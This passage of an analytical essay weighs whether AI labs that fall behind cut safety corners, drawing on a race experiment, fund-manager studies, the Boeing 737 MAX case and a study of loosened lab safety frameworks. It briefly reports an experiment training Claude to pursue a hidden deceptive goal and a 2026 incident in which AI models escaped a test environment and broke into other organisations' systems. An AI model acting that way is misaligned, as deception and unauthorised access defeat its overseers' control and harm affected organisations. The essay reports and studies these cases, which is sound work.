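Events in 2022 give some support to the first premise. Amodei decided that summer not to release a powerful model, but OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months later, so Anthropic's restraint did not hold the industry back. However, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic v. OpenAI*, OpenAI had heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, immediately told staff to speed up a competing product. ChatGPT came out two weeks later. If the four people behind that account are right, Anthropic hastened the boom by being a capable competitor, before it had released anything. Zvi raises the general objection in *On Dario’s Second Pacing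 the Frontier Essay* that a lab that races to the frontier to set an example also gives other labs a reason to race.

Rivals do not always carry on, either. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reported that OpenAI paused training of GPT-6 Astra for a little over two weeks in 2026, after its AI agents had behaved in unintended ways. When Amodei called for a slower pace in an essay that September, Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all agreed. These events are weak grounds for expecting a rival to match a long pause, since OpenAI was responding to trouble with its own systems and agreeing with an essay is easy. But they do suggest that D can change, and that a lab should not treat its rivals' conduct as fixed.

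A defender can reply that rivals copy measures that require little sacrifice and ignore those that require a lot. A company might well adopt a new kind of testing to please recruits but treat a competitor's pause as a chance to win customers and investors. The defender might add that a leader who proposes a joint halt is giving up a likely win, so the proposal looks less self-serving than it would from a lagging lab. This reply removes the contradiction but weakens the second premise, because if rivals copy only the measures that require little sacrifice, being at the front lowers D only as much as those measures can.

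### Safety research a little behind the frontier

OpenAI reported in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. OpenAI has an interest in that conclusion, and its claim compares its strongest models with its own weaker ones rather than a lab in first place with a lab in third.

In 2023, Vox described an experiment by Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic. He was training a version of Claude to pursue a hidden goal, such as working the word "paperclip" into its answers, to learn whether standard training would remove the deception. Kaplan warned him not to assume that the deception would survive. The experiment required control over the training of a capable model, so an outsider who could only send questions to a finished chatbot could not have run it. But it did not require the most capable model in the world, and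 Claude was not the most capable in 2023.

Some dangers appear first in the newest systems. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 AI agents took part. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, called the attack arguably the most serious incident of its kind. It also noted that models from Anthropic and Meta, accidentally left without proper containment, had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Meta had not led Epoch AI's index at any point since March 2025, so a lab well behind the leader can also run into failures like these in its own models.

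Defenders can say that a lab which studies last year's failures will deliver its remedies too late. The force of this objection depends on how far the lab lags. Two points on Epoch AI's index correspond to about seven weeks of progress, and a delay of that length seems unlikely to make safety research useless, though a pause of several years might. The need to study advanced models is therefore a better argument against a long unilateral halt than against a slower release or a longer round of tests.

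### Influence without first place

Two of Anthropic's clearest successes came while it was behind. It published the first safety framework in September 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was the strongest model, and eleven other companies eventually wrote their own. In his reply to Calvin, Amodei said Anthropic also played a key role in SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. California enacted the law in September 2025, during the long period when Anthropic trailed on Epoch AI's scores. Both cases are evidence against the idea that a lab has to be first, but they don't show that a minor developer could have done the same, because Anthropic was close to the front each time.

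Commercial success may matter as much as capability. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking skills, and seven days later OpenAI announced a restricted model of its own, GPT-5.4-Cyber. Infobae's *OpenAI imita a Anthropic en todo, menos en lo único que importa* (2026) discussed this alongside several Anthropic products that OpenAI had also imitated. At the time, Anthropic's annualised revenue of $30 billion appeared to have overtaken OpenAI's. OpenAI may have been following Anthropic because it was winning customers, whatever OpenAI thought of its safety policy.

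Other labs stopped imitating Anthropic when doing so would have meant losing a major customer. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. Infobae reported that OpenAI and xAI signed contracts without those limits. Google signed one on 28 April, although 950 of its employees had urged it to follow Anthropic.

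Influence was quicker in September 2026, when Amodei promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have and Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day. Altman also wrote that OpenAI had been discussing a slower pace for weeks, so it may already have been inclined to agree.

Anthropic's use of its lead in early 2026 is better evidence for keeping up. Amodei told Calvin that the company had models of the Mythos class in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger protections against hacking. He thought the delay had used up a large part of a lead of several months. A lab that is behind has no lead to give up for the sake of caution. But this justifies loosening a promise only if the lab gets ahead as a result and then slows down, and rivals may well copy the loosening sooner than they copy the restraint.

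### When the lab would have to stop

Olson calls Anthropic's reasoning unfalsifiable and circular. That goes slightly too far, since facts could defeat it. Under the break-even condition, the lab should not loosen its commitments if its own risk afterward would be as high as its rivals'. But the lab itself estimates both risks, and few people who work at a company will conclude that it is as dangerous as its competitors.

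The condition also sets no limit on the risk, as long as it is lower with the lab than without it. Suppose a lab has a 10% chance of winning, and disaster is 80% likely if it wins and 81% likely if a rival does. The total risk is 80.9% if the lab continues and 81% if it drops out, so by this reasoning it should continue. Hubinger, who by 2026 led Anthropic's alignment science team, wrote that year that he saw a more than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade. Someone who accepts the keep-up argument can hold that view and still work at a frontier lab, if the danger would be greater without the lab.

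Amodei wrote in November 2026 that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This limit does not come from the keep-up argument, which would still support continuing if the rivals were worse. He did not say what level of risk would trigger it or how Anthropic would decide. Defenders of a flexible policy would answer that a lab can pause without having promised to, and that nobody can list in advance the circumstances in which a pause would help, because so much depends on the political climate and on what evidence would persuade others. That may be true, but it leaves outsiders unable to tell whether a given lab would ever stop.

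Another problem arises when more than one lab reasons this way. Suppose two labs are equally likely to win, and each has a 15% risk of causing a disaster if it wins but believes the other's risk is 30%. Each could raise its chance of winning to 60% by letting its own risk rise to 17%. By its own estimates, each should do so, because the overall risk would fall from 22.5% to 22.2%. If both do it, their chances of winning return to 50% and the actual risk of disaster rises from 15% to 17%. The increase in this invented example is small, but both labs can repeat the step for as long as each believes it is the more careful one.

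### OpenAI's promise to help a careful leader

OpenAI claimed in its Charter that it had to be at the cutting edge, but it also committed to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before it does. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI wrote that it feared a late race to AGI "without time for adequate safety precautions". It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggested as a typical trigger "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

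If hurrying to catch up would make a lagging lab more likely than the leader to cause a disaster, any increase in the lagging lab's chance of winning raises the overall risk. Dropping out can also give the leader time to take more care, unless a third company is close behind. A lab that cares only about avoiding disaster would help a careful leader and try to keep up only if the leader were careless.

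OpenAI would also have to decide whether the leading project is one it should assist, and the Charter doesn't provide for an outside judge. OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, told staff in a 2026 memo that Anthropic had built its story on fear, according to Infobae. A company whose executives talk this way about a rival is unlikely to decide to assist it.

The clause still stands, though its legal force is doubtful. When OpenAI converted its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025, it agreed with the California Attorney General (2025) that the new company would publish the Charter as its principles for carrying out its mission. Delaware's Attorney General obtained a similar commitment (Delaware News, 2025). Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) welcomed this as a renewal of the promise, but pointed out that the clause is not in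 the certificate of incorporation, where it would have to be to bind the company legally.

Since then OpenAI has given the clause little prominence. In April, Altman (2026) set out five principles for the company in *Our principles* without mentioning it. In the closest passage, he expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further, which is much less than ceasing to compete. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in August. In September, Not For Private Gain asked the company to confirm in its first annual report that it remained committed to the clause, and to describe how it had prepared to use it.

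Even if OpenAI were willing to follow the clause, it would find it hard to apply in a close race. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in June 2026 was too small to be certain, so neither company was clearly going to reach AGI first. That month, OpenAI announced that it had confidentially filed to list its shares, a week after Anthropic announced the same. OpenAI's directors must disregard shareholders' financial interests when they decide on safety and security, but the company has not publicly explained what it thinks "safety and security" covers, and a decision to stop competing might not qualify.

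## Whether people and firms that fall behind take more risk

In the race models, every team works out its best move and makes it. People and companies often don't, so the prediction that a laggard takes less care has to be checked against what laggards do. The most direct evidence comes from a 2026 experiment in which volunteers raced each other in pairs. Older research looks at fund managers who trail their rivals and companies that miss their targets. Most of it measures how much people gamble, which is not quite the same as how careless they are.

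### A race between two volunteers

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited people online, matched them in pairs and asked each to play a company in a technological race. Their main analysis covers 338 participants. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. After each round they saw each other's choice and position, so the race resembled the public-knowledge case in the models.

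Each race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one. The average race lasted 9.6 rounds. Players earned experimental units worth £2 per 100. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 unit for the round, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The player ahead at the end also won a prize of 100 units, or 50 each for a tie, so nearly all the money depended on who finished ahead.

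A winner who had chosen Unsafe risked a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%. Under the 60% cap, a winner who chose Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% risk. The loser faced no such risk, so precautions helped only the winner, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

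These rules rewarded a small amount of risk under every cap. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe tie and earn 59 units each. If one of them chooses Unsafe just once, that player finishes half a step ahead and earns 110.4 units. Even under the 90% cap, the risk of a setback is only 10%, so the player can expect about 99 units. If both players choose Unsafe in every round, each can expect about 61 units under the 10% cap, 27 under the 60% cap and 7 under the 90% cap. Under the two higher caps, each player therefore gains by taking slightly more risk than the other, but both earn less if they always choose Unsafe than if they always choose Safe.

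Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered their hypotheses before collecting data, which stops researchers from choosing a hypothesis to fit the results. They expected players to be more careful under the 90% cap than under the 60% cap, and expected players' taste for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, to predict how often they chose Unsafe. But players chose Unsafe 56% of the time under both caps, and their taste for risk did not significantly predict how often they did so.

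The researchers added the 10% cap later, and participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time under it. The comparison with the 60% cap is less reliable because South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group but only 23% of the 60% group. In a regression controlling for nationality and other characteristics, the cap had no significant effect.

### How much being behind mattered

The finding in the paper's title comes from an exploratory analysis done after the registered hypotheses failed. Such findings are more likely to be due to chance, because researchers can look for many patterns and some will appear by luck. Fernández Domingos and Han used 2,888 decisions from the second round onward to estimate how the odds of an Unsafe choice depended on the players' previous choices and how far apart the players were. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 50%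 chance means odds of 1.

After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead multiplied their odds of choosing Unsafe by about 0.74. A player who would choose Unsafe half the time when level would therefore choose it 57% of the time when one step behind and 43% when one step ahead. If position made no difference, an effect at least this large would appear about 5% of the time (p = 0.048, just under the usual limit of 0.05). When the researchers left out each player's first-round choice, the multiplier rose to 0.79 and the p-value to 0.11, which is not significant.

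After a player's own Unsafe choice, the effect ran the other way, and players who were ahead became more likely to choose Unsafe again. The following estimates come from the version that includes the first-round choice. For illustration, they assume a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe when the players are level:

| Choices in the previous round | Effect of each step ahead on the odds of Unsafe | Chance of Unsafe, one step behind | Chance of Unsafe, one step ahead |
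|---|---|---|---|
| Both Safe | × 0.74 | 57% | 43% |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | × 0.92 | 52% | 48% |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | × 1.19 | 46% | 54% |
| Both Unsafe | × 1.23 | 45% | 55% |

Participants chose Unsafe more often than Safe, so the last two rows describe most of their decisions. When the researchers estimated a single effect of position across all four situations, players who were ahead were slightly, but not significantly, more likely to choose Unsafe. The title therefore describes only some of the situations players faced.

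The rival's last move predicted a player's choice better than the player's position did. If the players were level and both had chosen Safe, a switch by the rival to Unsafe multiplied the player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.8 (p = 0.002). That would raise a 50% chance to 65%. Being two steps behind after both players had chosen Safe had about the same effect, but a two-step gap takes at least four rounds to open. Most of this looks more like copying a rival than a desperate attempt to catch up. But the result depends on the statistical method. In the type of regression that the researchers had registered in advance, the rival's last move and the player's position both narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057 and p = 0.064).

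Winners chose Unsafe more often than losers, but this follows from the rules, because each extra Unsafe choice was worth half a step and there was no other way to get ahead. A player could therefore fall behind only by choosing Safe more often than the rival had. This made cautious people more likely to be behind, which could hide some of the pressure to catch up. But everyone who was behind also had a rival who had taken more risks, so what looks like an effort to catch up could be retaliation. An experiment that gave one player a head start at random would separate these explanations. AI labs can also fall behind for reasons unrelated to caution, such as having less computing power.

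Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population with four strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that copy the rival's last move but differ in their first move. The simulation roughly reproduced the differences between the three caps, although none of the strategies considers who is ahead. The researchers regard the copying strategies as simplified versions of what people do, including their reactions to distance. Still, the simulation suggests that copying alone could produce the differences between the caps.

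### What the volunteers did not have to consider

An Unsafe choice could lead to a setback that cost the winner a few pounds, but no one else, including the rival, would lose anything. A catastrophe caused by an AI model would mostly harm people outside the company that built it. People might take more care because others could be hurt, or less because others would bear most of the harm, and the experiment can't show which.

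The volunteers also had no stated safety mission or published promise to break. They decided within two minutes, with no colleagues to object and no board to overrule them. These differences could make a safety-focused lab more careful than the volunteers. But a lab also has investors, customers and employees whose shares lose value if it falls behind, so it is unclear whether the experiment exaggerates the pressure.

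The experiment is better evidence for a general tendency to respond to risk by taking risks than for a prediction about any particular company. Its finding about how position affects risk-taking fits earlier experiments cited by Fernández Domingos and Han, in which people often took greater risks when they had little chance of winning or when the winner took most of the prize. Professional investors compete in a similar contest every year for much larger sums.

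### Fund managers who trail at mid-year

A mutual fund pools many investors' money and usually earns fees in proportion to its size. *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* (2024) explains that new money tends to go to the funds with the best results in the calendar year. A fund near the top gains a lot by moving up a few places, while a fund near the bottom loses little by dropping further. This gives a manager who is behind at mid-year a reason to take more risk.

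Suppose a fund is 4 percentage points behind the leader in June, and the gap typically changes by 4 points in half a year. If those changes follow a normal distribution, the fund has about a 16% chance of overtaking the leader by the end of the year. If its manager buys riskier shares, so that the typical change is 8 points, the chance rises to 31%. A bad half-year could then leave the fund 12 points behind instead of 8, but few new investors would choose it in either case. A manager who is 4 points ahead has the opposite incentive, because buying riskier shares would roughly double the chance of losing the lead.

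Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996), in *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, studied 334 growth funds between 1976 and 1991. They measured risk by volatility, the amount by which a fund's returns go up and down. Funds that were losing at mid-year tended to raise their volatility by more in the rest of the year than funds that were winning, as we would expect if funds were competing for new money.

*Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments* (Busse, 2001) found that the tendency of trailing fund managers to take more risk disappeared when volatility was measured with daily returns instead of monthly ones. Half a year contains only six monthly returns but about 125 daily ones, so daily returns give a much more precise estimate of volatility. The monthly estimates were also biased, because a fund's return on one day is correlated with its return on the next. The best-known evidence that trailing managers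 take more risk may therefore result more from how economists measured volatility than from what managers did. Later studies have had mixed results.

One reason for the mixed results could be that trailing managers respond differently depending on whether the fear of dismissal or the hope of a bonus matters more. In *Employment risk, compensation incentives, and managerial risk taking*, Kempf, Ruenzi and Thiele (2009) found that managers with poor mid-year results tended to reduce their risk compared with the leaders when the fear of losing a job mattered more. In rising markets, trailing managers thought dismissal unlikely and took more risk in the second half of the year to win their bonuses, according to Les Echos (2008), a French newspaper that covered an earlier version of the study.

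*Fund Flows, Performance, Managerial Career Concerns, and Risk Taking* found a roughly U-shaped pattern in a large sample of fund managers, with those far behind and those far ahead more likely than those in the middle to increase their risk relative to other funds. Other things being equal, managers took less risk when they were in greater danger of being fired. A manager who is far ahead can survive a bad year, while one who is very far behind may expect to lose the job anyway and so has little to gain from caution.

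For AI labs, how leaders behave matters as much as how laggards behave, because if leaders gamble too, a laggard's gamble is weak evidence that being behind caused it. Volatility is also a poor measure of danger, since a fund manager can gamble on unusual shares without breaking any rule or putting anyone in physical danger.

### Companies that miss their own targets

A company may judge itself by its own past results or by its rivals' results, and it can be ahead on one measure and behind on the other. *Variable Risk Preferences and the Focus of Attention* (James March and Zur Shapira, 1992) describes a decision-maker who looks at both a target and a level below which the business or career would not survive. People who are below their target and focused on reaching it take more risk as the shortfall grows, but if they are focused on survival, they take less risk as they get closer to ruin.

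In *Performance, Aspirations, and Risky Organizational Change* (1998), Henrich Greve studied American radio stations. A station that changes its format, such as its style of music, may lose its old listeners without gaining new ones. Greve compared each station's audience with its own past audience and with those of similar stations, and found that stations that fell short were more likely to change format.

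Greve's finding supports the idea that companies take chances when they fall short of a target, but changing a radio station's format endangers nobody. An AI lab could respond to a shortfall by putting its money into an unproven training method while leaving its tests and safeguards unchanged. The finding suggests that a lagging lab is more likely to take some kind of risk, but it doesn't show that the lab will compromise on safety.

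Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton (1981) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Threat-Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*. They reviewed research on individuals, groups and organisations under threat and argued that all three tend to become rigid. They consider less information, concentrate control in fewer hands and fall back on what they already know how to do. This can help if the threat is familiar, but the old routine may be the wrong response if circumstances have changed.

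If a threatened lab becomes rigid, how careful it is would depend on the routines it had before it fell behind. A lab used to releasing a new model every few months would keep releasing them, perhaps while its leaders listen less to people who object. If long testing is an equally firm habit, rigidity could protect that testing.

### Boeing's answer to the A320neo

Falling behind can lead an aviation company to make decisions that put lives at risk, as in the well-documented case of Boeing's 737 MAX. The main official account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation.

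In December 2010 Boeing's rival Airbus launched the A320neo, an existing airliner with new engines that promised up to 15% better fuel efficiency. A month later James Albaugh, the head of Boeing's commercial aircraft business, told employees that Boeing would probably design a new small aircraft rather than put new engines on its 737. In the spring of 2011, the chief executive of American Airlines called Boeing's chief executive to say that American, which had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade, was about to order hundreds from Airbus. By August, Boeing had decided to put new engines on the 737 after all and launched the 737 MAX, an updated version of an aircraft that regulators had first certified in 1967. An industry analyst estimated that a new design would cost about $10 billion and new engines for the 737 about $3 billion.

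The larger engines had to sit further forward and higher on the wings, which made the nose more likely to pitch up in some conditions. To counter this, Boeing added software called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor measuring the angle of the aircraft to the oncoming air. False sensor readings set off MCAS repeatedly on one flight in October 2018 and another in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

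According to the committee, pressure to compete with the A320neo led Boeing to work extensively to cut costs and keep the 737 MAX on schedule. Managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room. In 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours of work from tests of the aircraft's electronics to save money.

A sales contract added to the pressure. In December 2011 Boeing agreed to give Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if regulators required simulator training for pilots who already flew the previous 737. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on another 191 aircraft, so such a requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

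Boeing made avoiding simulator training a design objective, which affected safety decisions. In 2013 managers rejected an additional speed indicator because of its cost and because it might have made the training necessary. The same year, employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, since calling it a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". A Boeing test pilot had already taken more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, although official guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four. The pilot judged the result catastrophic, and the committee found no evidence that Boeing had shared it with the American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

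The Boeing case shows how competition can weaken safety through a series of smaller decisions, without anyone deciding to build a dangerous aircraft. Boeing did not need to rewrite a published policy, and after the first crash a draft FAA review concluded that the company had complied with the regulations. An AI lab could likewise act less cautiously without changing its safety framework.

It is harder to say how much of this happened because Boeing was behind. The timing fits, since Boeing changed its plans after its position got worse. But Airbus had also put new engines on an old design, and it was not the company trying to catch up. The committee investigated Boeing and the FAA, not Airbus, so its findings do not show whether Airbus engineers worked under similar deadlines.

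Boeing also had problems that predated the A320neo. Current and former employees told the committee that financial goals had gradually displaced engineering ones after the 1997 merger with McDonnell Douglas. Boeing's 787, an earlier, larger aircraft, was grounded in January 2013 after two battery incidents. Investigators found flawed safety assumptions and inadequate FAA oversight there too. Losses on the 787 gave Boeing another reason to want a profitable 737 quickly.

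The pressure also outlasted the commercial threat. When the FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017, Boeing had more than 3,600 orders for it. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at the factory, warned that production pressure was affecting quality and safety, and that he was hesitant to put his family on a Boeing aircraft. Boeing kept increasing production. By then it was under pressure to fill orders for a very successful product, which can strain safety as much as having to catch up.

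A single case cannot show how often companies respond this way, and examples of restraint are harder to find than disasters. Congress investigated Boeing because two of its aircraft had crashed. A company that fell behind, kept its standards and lost some sales would not have attracted a comparable investigation.

Boeing's response also fits both theories about companies under threat. It dropped an expensive new design and returned to a familiar product, which looks like rigidity. But the familiar product, with larger engines and a tight schedule, turned out to be the more dangerous choice. A company can therefore take less commercial risk and more safety risk at the same time.

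### When a laggard gambles and when it freezes

Research on funds and companies suggests that a laggard is most likely to take more risk when catching up would bring a large reward, falling further behind would do little harm, and its survival is not in doubt. It is more likely to become cautious or rigid when failure could end the business or the careers of the people in charge, unless they expect to be ruined anyway and have little left to protect.

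A well-funded lab that is a few months behind looks more like the fund manager in a rising market than the one who fears dismissal. It can survive a disappointing model, and it has a lot to gain from a better one. Anthropic was in that position in April 2026, when it trailed OpenAI in capability but apparently not in revenue. But such a lab can do well in second place, so it has less reason to gamble than a contestant who gets nothing for losing. However, if its managers think that the first company to build a decisive system will shape everything that follows, they will see a contest with one large prize, whatever their current revenue.

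If investors withdrew or a lab could no longer pay for computing power, its managers might avoid new risks for fear that an accident would finish the company. But they might also keep to a release schedule that brings in money and decide they can no longer afford long tests. Fear of failure makes managers more careful about safety only if they expect an accident to hurt them more than a late release would.

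How much time safeguards take also affects whether a lab that gambles will gamble with them. Cutting outside testing from a month to a week would recover almost half of the gap for a lab that is seven weeks behind. The same cut would make little difference to a lab that is seven months behind, and a new training method would be a more sensible gamble. The temptation to shorten tests should therefore be greatest in a close race. The leader would feel it too, since three weeks could be enough to keep it in front.

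## What the revised safety frameworks say and how they have moved

Developers publish their safety frameworks, so anyone can compare versions to check whether a company has loosened its commitments. Zhu (2026) did this across the industry in *Silent Revision*. Of the twelve developers with a framework, seven had issued at least two versions. Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions from these seven developers, and 173 of the commitments appeared only in the newer version of a pair.

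### How Zhu counted the changes

Zhu treated any statement in which a company promises to do something as a commitment, whether its wording is strong ("must") or weak ("may"). Zhu looked for each commitment's counterpart in the next version and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to another document. A change was material if it altered at least one of six things: what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who has to act, how firm the promise is, what the company will disclose, or what the company must do after a given test result. A commitment that became stricter in one way and looser in another counted as weakened.

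Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research is a typical case. In the older version, a model crossed the threshold if it had been used, or could be used, to make progress substantially faster ("e.g. 2x") than in 2020–2024. The September 2025 version counts only actual use and compares progress with "historical rates". Google DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its thresholds, but Zhu coded the change as a weakening because the company had dropped the number. The move from possible to actual use may matter more, since a model now crosses the threshold only after the acceleration has begun.

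Leaving aside the new commitments, Zhu found 306 material changes. In 230 of them (75%), the company had weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document, though only eight were moves. Excluding the 54 changes that went in both directions, the share falls to 70%.

The additions matter more. If every new commitment counted as a gain, weakenings would make up 230 of 479 changes, or 48%. Counting this way probably overstates the companies' progress, because a new commitment may only be a promise to consider something. But a revised framework can cover more than the old one even if most of the old commitments have become looser.

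Zhu also gives every commitment the same weight. Microsoft now promises to discuss improvements to its framework every twelve months instead of every six. This counts as one weakening, and so does Anthropic's removal in 2026 of a promise to pause training until its security was good enough. The totals therefore measure how often companies loosened their commitments, not how much the changes matter for safety.

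### Where each developer stood when it revised

Zhu did not examine whether companies loosened their commitments after falling behind. The comparison in the last column of the table below uses Epoch AI's scores for released models and is not part of the study. "Weakened" includes commitments that the company removed or moved.

| Developer and new version | Date | Weakened | Strengthened | Added | Position among released models |
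|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | 47 | 10 | 22 | Behind OpenAI for the past 33 days |
| Anthropic, 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | 56 | 4 | 26 | Slightly behind OpenAI |
| OpenAI, 2 | 15 April 2025 | 30 | 2 | 10 | Behind Google for 15 days, ahead again the next day |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | 17 | 7 | 8 | Behind OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind, 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | 6 | 10 | 11 | Behind OpenAI |
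| Meta, 2 | 7 April 2026 | 11 | 13 | 57 | Behind, with no time in first place since March 2025 |
| xAI, second draft | 20 February 2025 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Behind OpenAI |
| xAI, August 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 17 | 10 | 7 | Behind OpenAI |
| xAI, December 2025 | 30 December 2025 | 1 | 3 | 5 | Behind OpenAI |
| xAI, June 2026 | 30 June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 | Behind Anthropic |

The remaining two pairs come from Microsoft, which weakened 9 commitments and strengthened 4, and the South Korean company Naver, which weakened 11 and strengthened 4.

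None of the companies in the table had the best released model on the day it published its revision, so the most important comparison, between leaders and laggards, is almost impossible. OpenAI came closest to being a leader, since it revised its framework the day before it retook first place. It weakened 30 of the 32 existing commitments it changed. Anthropic, which had been behind for 17 months, weakened about the same proportion in February 2026, 56 of the 60 it changed.

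Anthropic also loosened a commitment in July 2026, a month after Claude Fable 5 narrowly reached first place, so catching up is very unlikely to have been the reason. It had promised to show complete risk reports to all staff with regular clearance. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), at least 200 employees must see the complete reports, and the others see a version with a few deletions. The company explained that it was growing and that some of the information was very sensitive.

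Meta was further from the front than OpenAI or Anthropic, yet it mostly added commitments. It also strengthened slightly more of its existing commitments than it weakened, but it did weaken an important one. Meta had promised not to release a model that reached its "high" risk threshold, and it now allows release if safeguards reduce the risk to a moderate level. California's frontier AI law took effect three months before the revision, and legal requirements may explain some of the additions.

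In an earlier change, Meta had replaced the file of its first framework by 28 March 2025 without changing the version number. The original covered models that match or exceed existing frontier models in capability, but the replacement covered only those that exceed them. This suited a company that was behind, because a developer in third or fourth place could release a dangerous model outside the framework's scope if a rival already had an equally capable one. Zhu recorded this change separately from the twelve pairs.

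Google DeepMind trailed OpenAI at both of its revisions, but mostly weakened its commitments in 2025 and mostly strengthened them in 2026. xAI, which makes the Grok models, trailed throughout. It changed almost nothing in December 2025 and weakened 24 commitments six months later. One of those changes replaced a requirement that a model be dishonest in fewer than half the cases in a standard test with a general judgment about acceptable risk. Being behind cannot by itself explain why the same company moved in different directions, although the size of the gap may have played a part.

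Twelve pairs could not establish a cause even if the pattern were clearer. They come from only seven companies, and revisions by the same company are not independent. Two Anthropic revisions account for 103 of the 230 weakenings, and without Anthropic the share of weakenings falls from 75% to 67%. New laws, accidents and imitation also affected several companies over the same period. Zhu also left five Anthropic revisions out of the main count because the company had published them with every edit marked, so a study of disclosure did not need to trace them further. But one of the five gave Anthropic's oversight trust new powers, so leaving them out may make the company's record look more one-sided than it was.

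Google DeepMind and Meta revised their frameworks ten days apart in April 2026, so the timing and legal context of the two revisions were mostly the same, but both companies were lagging.

### What the companies disclosed

A company that loosens a commitment under pressure has a reason not to draw attention to it. Zhu also checked whether someone who read only the company's own account of a revision, such as a change log or blog post, would have learned of each change. xAI published no account of any of its revisions. The other companies' eight revisions contained 392 material changes. The companies announced 36% of these clearly enough to show what had changed and in which direction. For another 34%, they mentioned the commitment or the kind of commitment but not the direction or substance of the change. They did not mention the remaining 30%.

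In October 2024, for example, Anthropic described its new policy as "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards. The 2023 policy had made a general promise to pause training or delay deployment whenever Anthropic's ability to build models exceeded its ability to protect them. The nearest counterpart in the 2024 policy was a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if the required safeguards were not ready. Zhu found that Anthropic's account did not mention this change. Anthropic did keep a separate promise to pause training in some circumstances, so its description was incomplete but not plainly false.

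OpenAI's revision shows a similar contrast. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) advertised "stronger requirements" for reducing risk sufficiently. None of the twelve items in the change log mentioned that OpenAI had dropped a promise to continue giving outside researchers and governments access for testing. The framework still provides for outside evaluation, but at OpenAI's discretion.

The companies did not clearly announce 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings (p = 0.022). They left out similar shares of each entirely (33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings), so most of the gap comes from vaguer mentions of weakenings. Zhu does not conclude that the companies meant to hide anything, since the people who write change logs may just be more enthusiastic about measures they have recently introduced.

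This result is less secure than the finding that most changes were weakenings. A Claude model did the first round of coding, following rules Zhu had written. Zhu then judged 244 of the 710 rows individually and accepted the other 466 after checking a sample of 45 and finding one wrong code. Three further runs of the same model differed from at least one of these codes on 249 rows. Zhu re-examined all 249, and this and a later review cut the share of changes that companies had not mentioned at all from 53% to 30%. The share of weakenings fell only from 77% to 75%.

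Two other Claude models then coded a sample of 50 rows. They agreed with Zhu on whether a change was material and which way it went, scoring 0.92 or better on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement on disclosure was only about 0.6, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Nearly all the disagreements were over whether an announcement was clear or vague, and the difference between weakenings and strengthenings depends on that distinction.

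No human other than Zhu coded the changes independently. The AI coders were all versions of Claude, so they may make the same errors, which would not show up as disagreement. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies in the study, though the large number of weakenings found in its policy does not suggest that the models favoured it.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, also concluded that some commitments had become weaker without clear justification. They noted that outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible adaptation from a weakening if a company does not list and explain its changes. They scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. The results predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite.

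Vague wording also makes it easier to loosen a commitment without changing its text. Every developer scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, because most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

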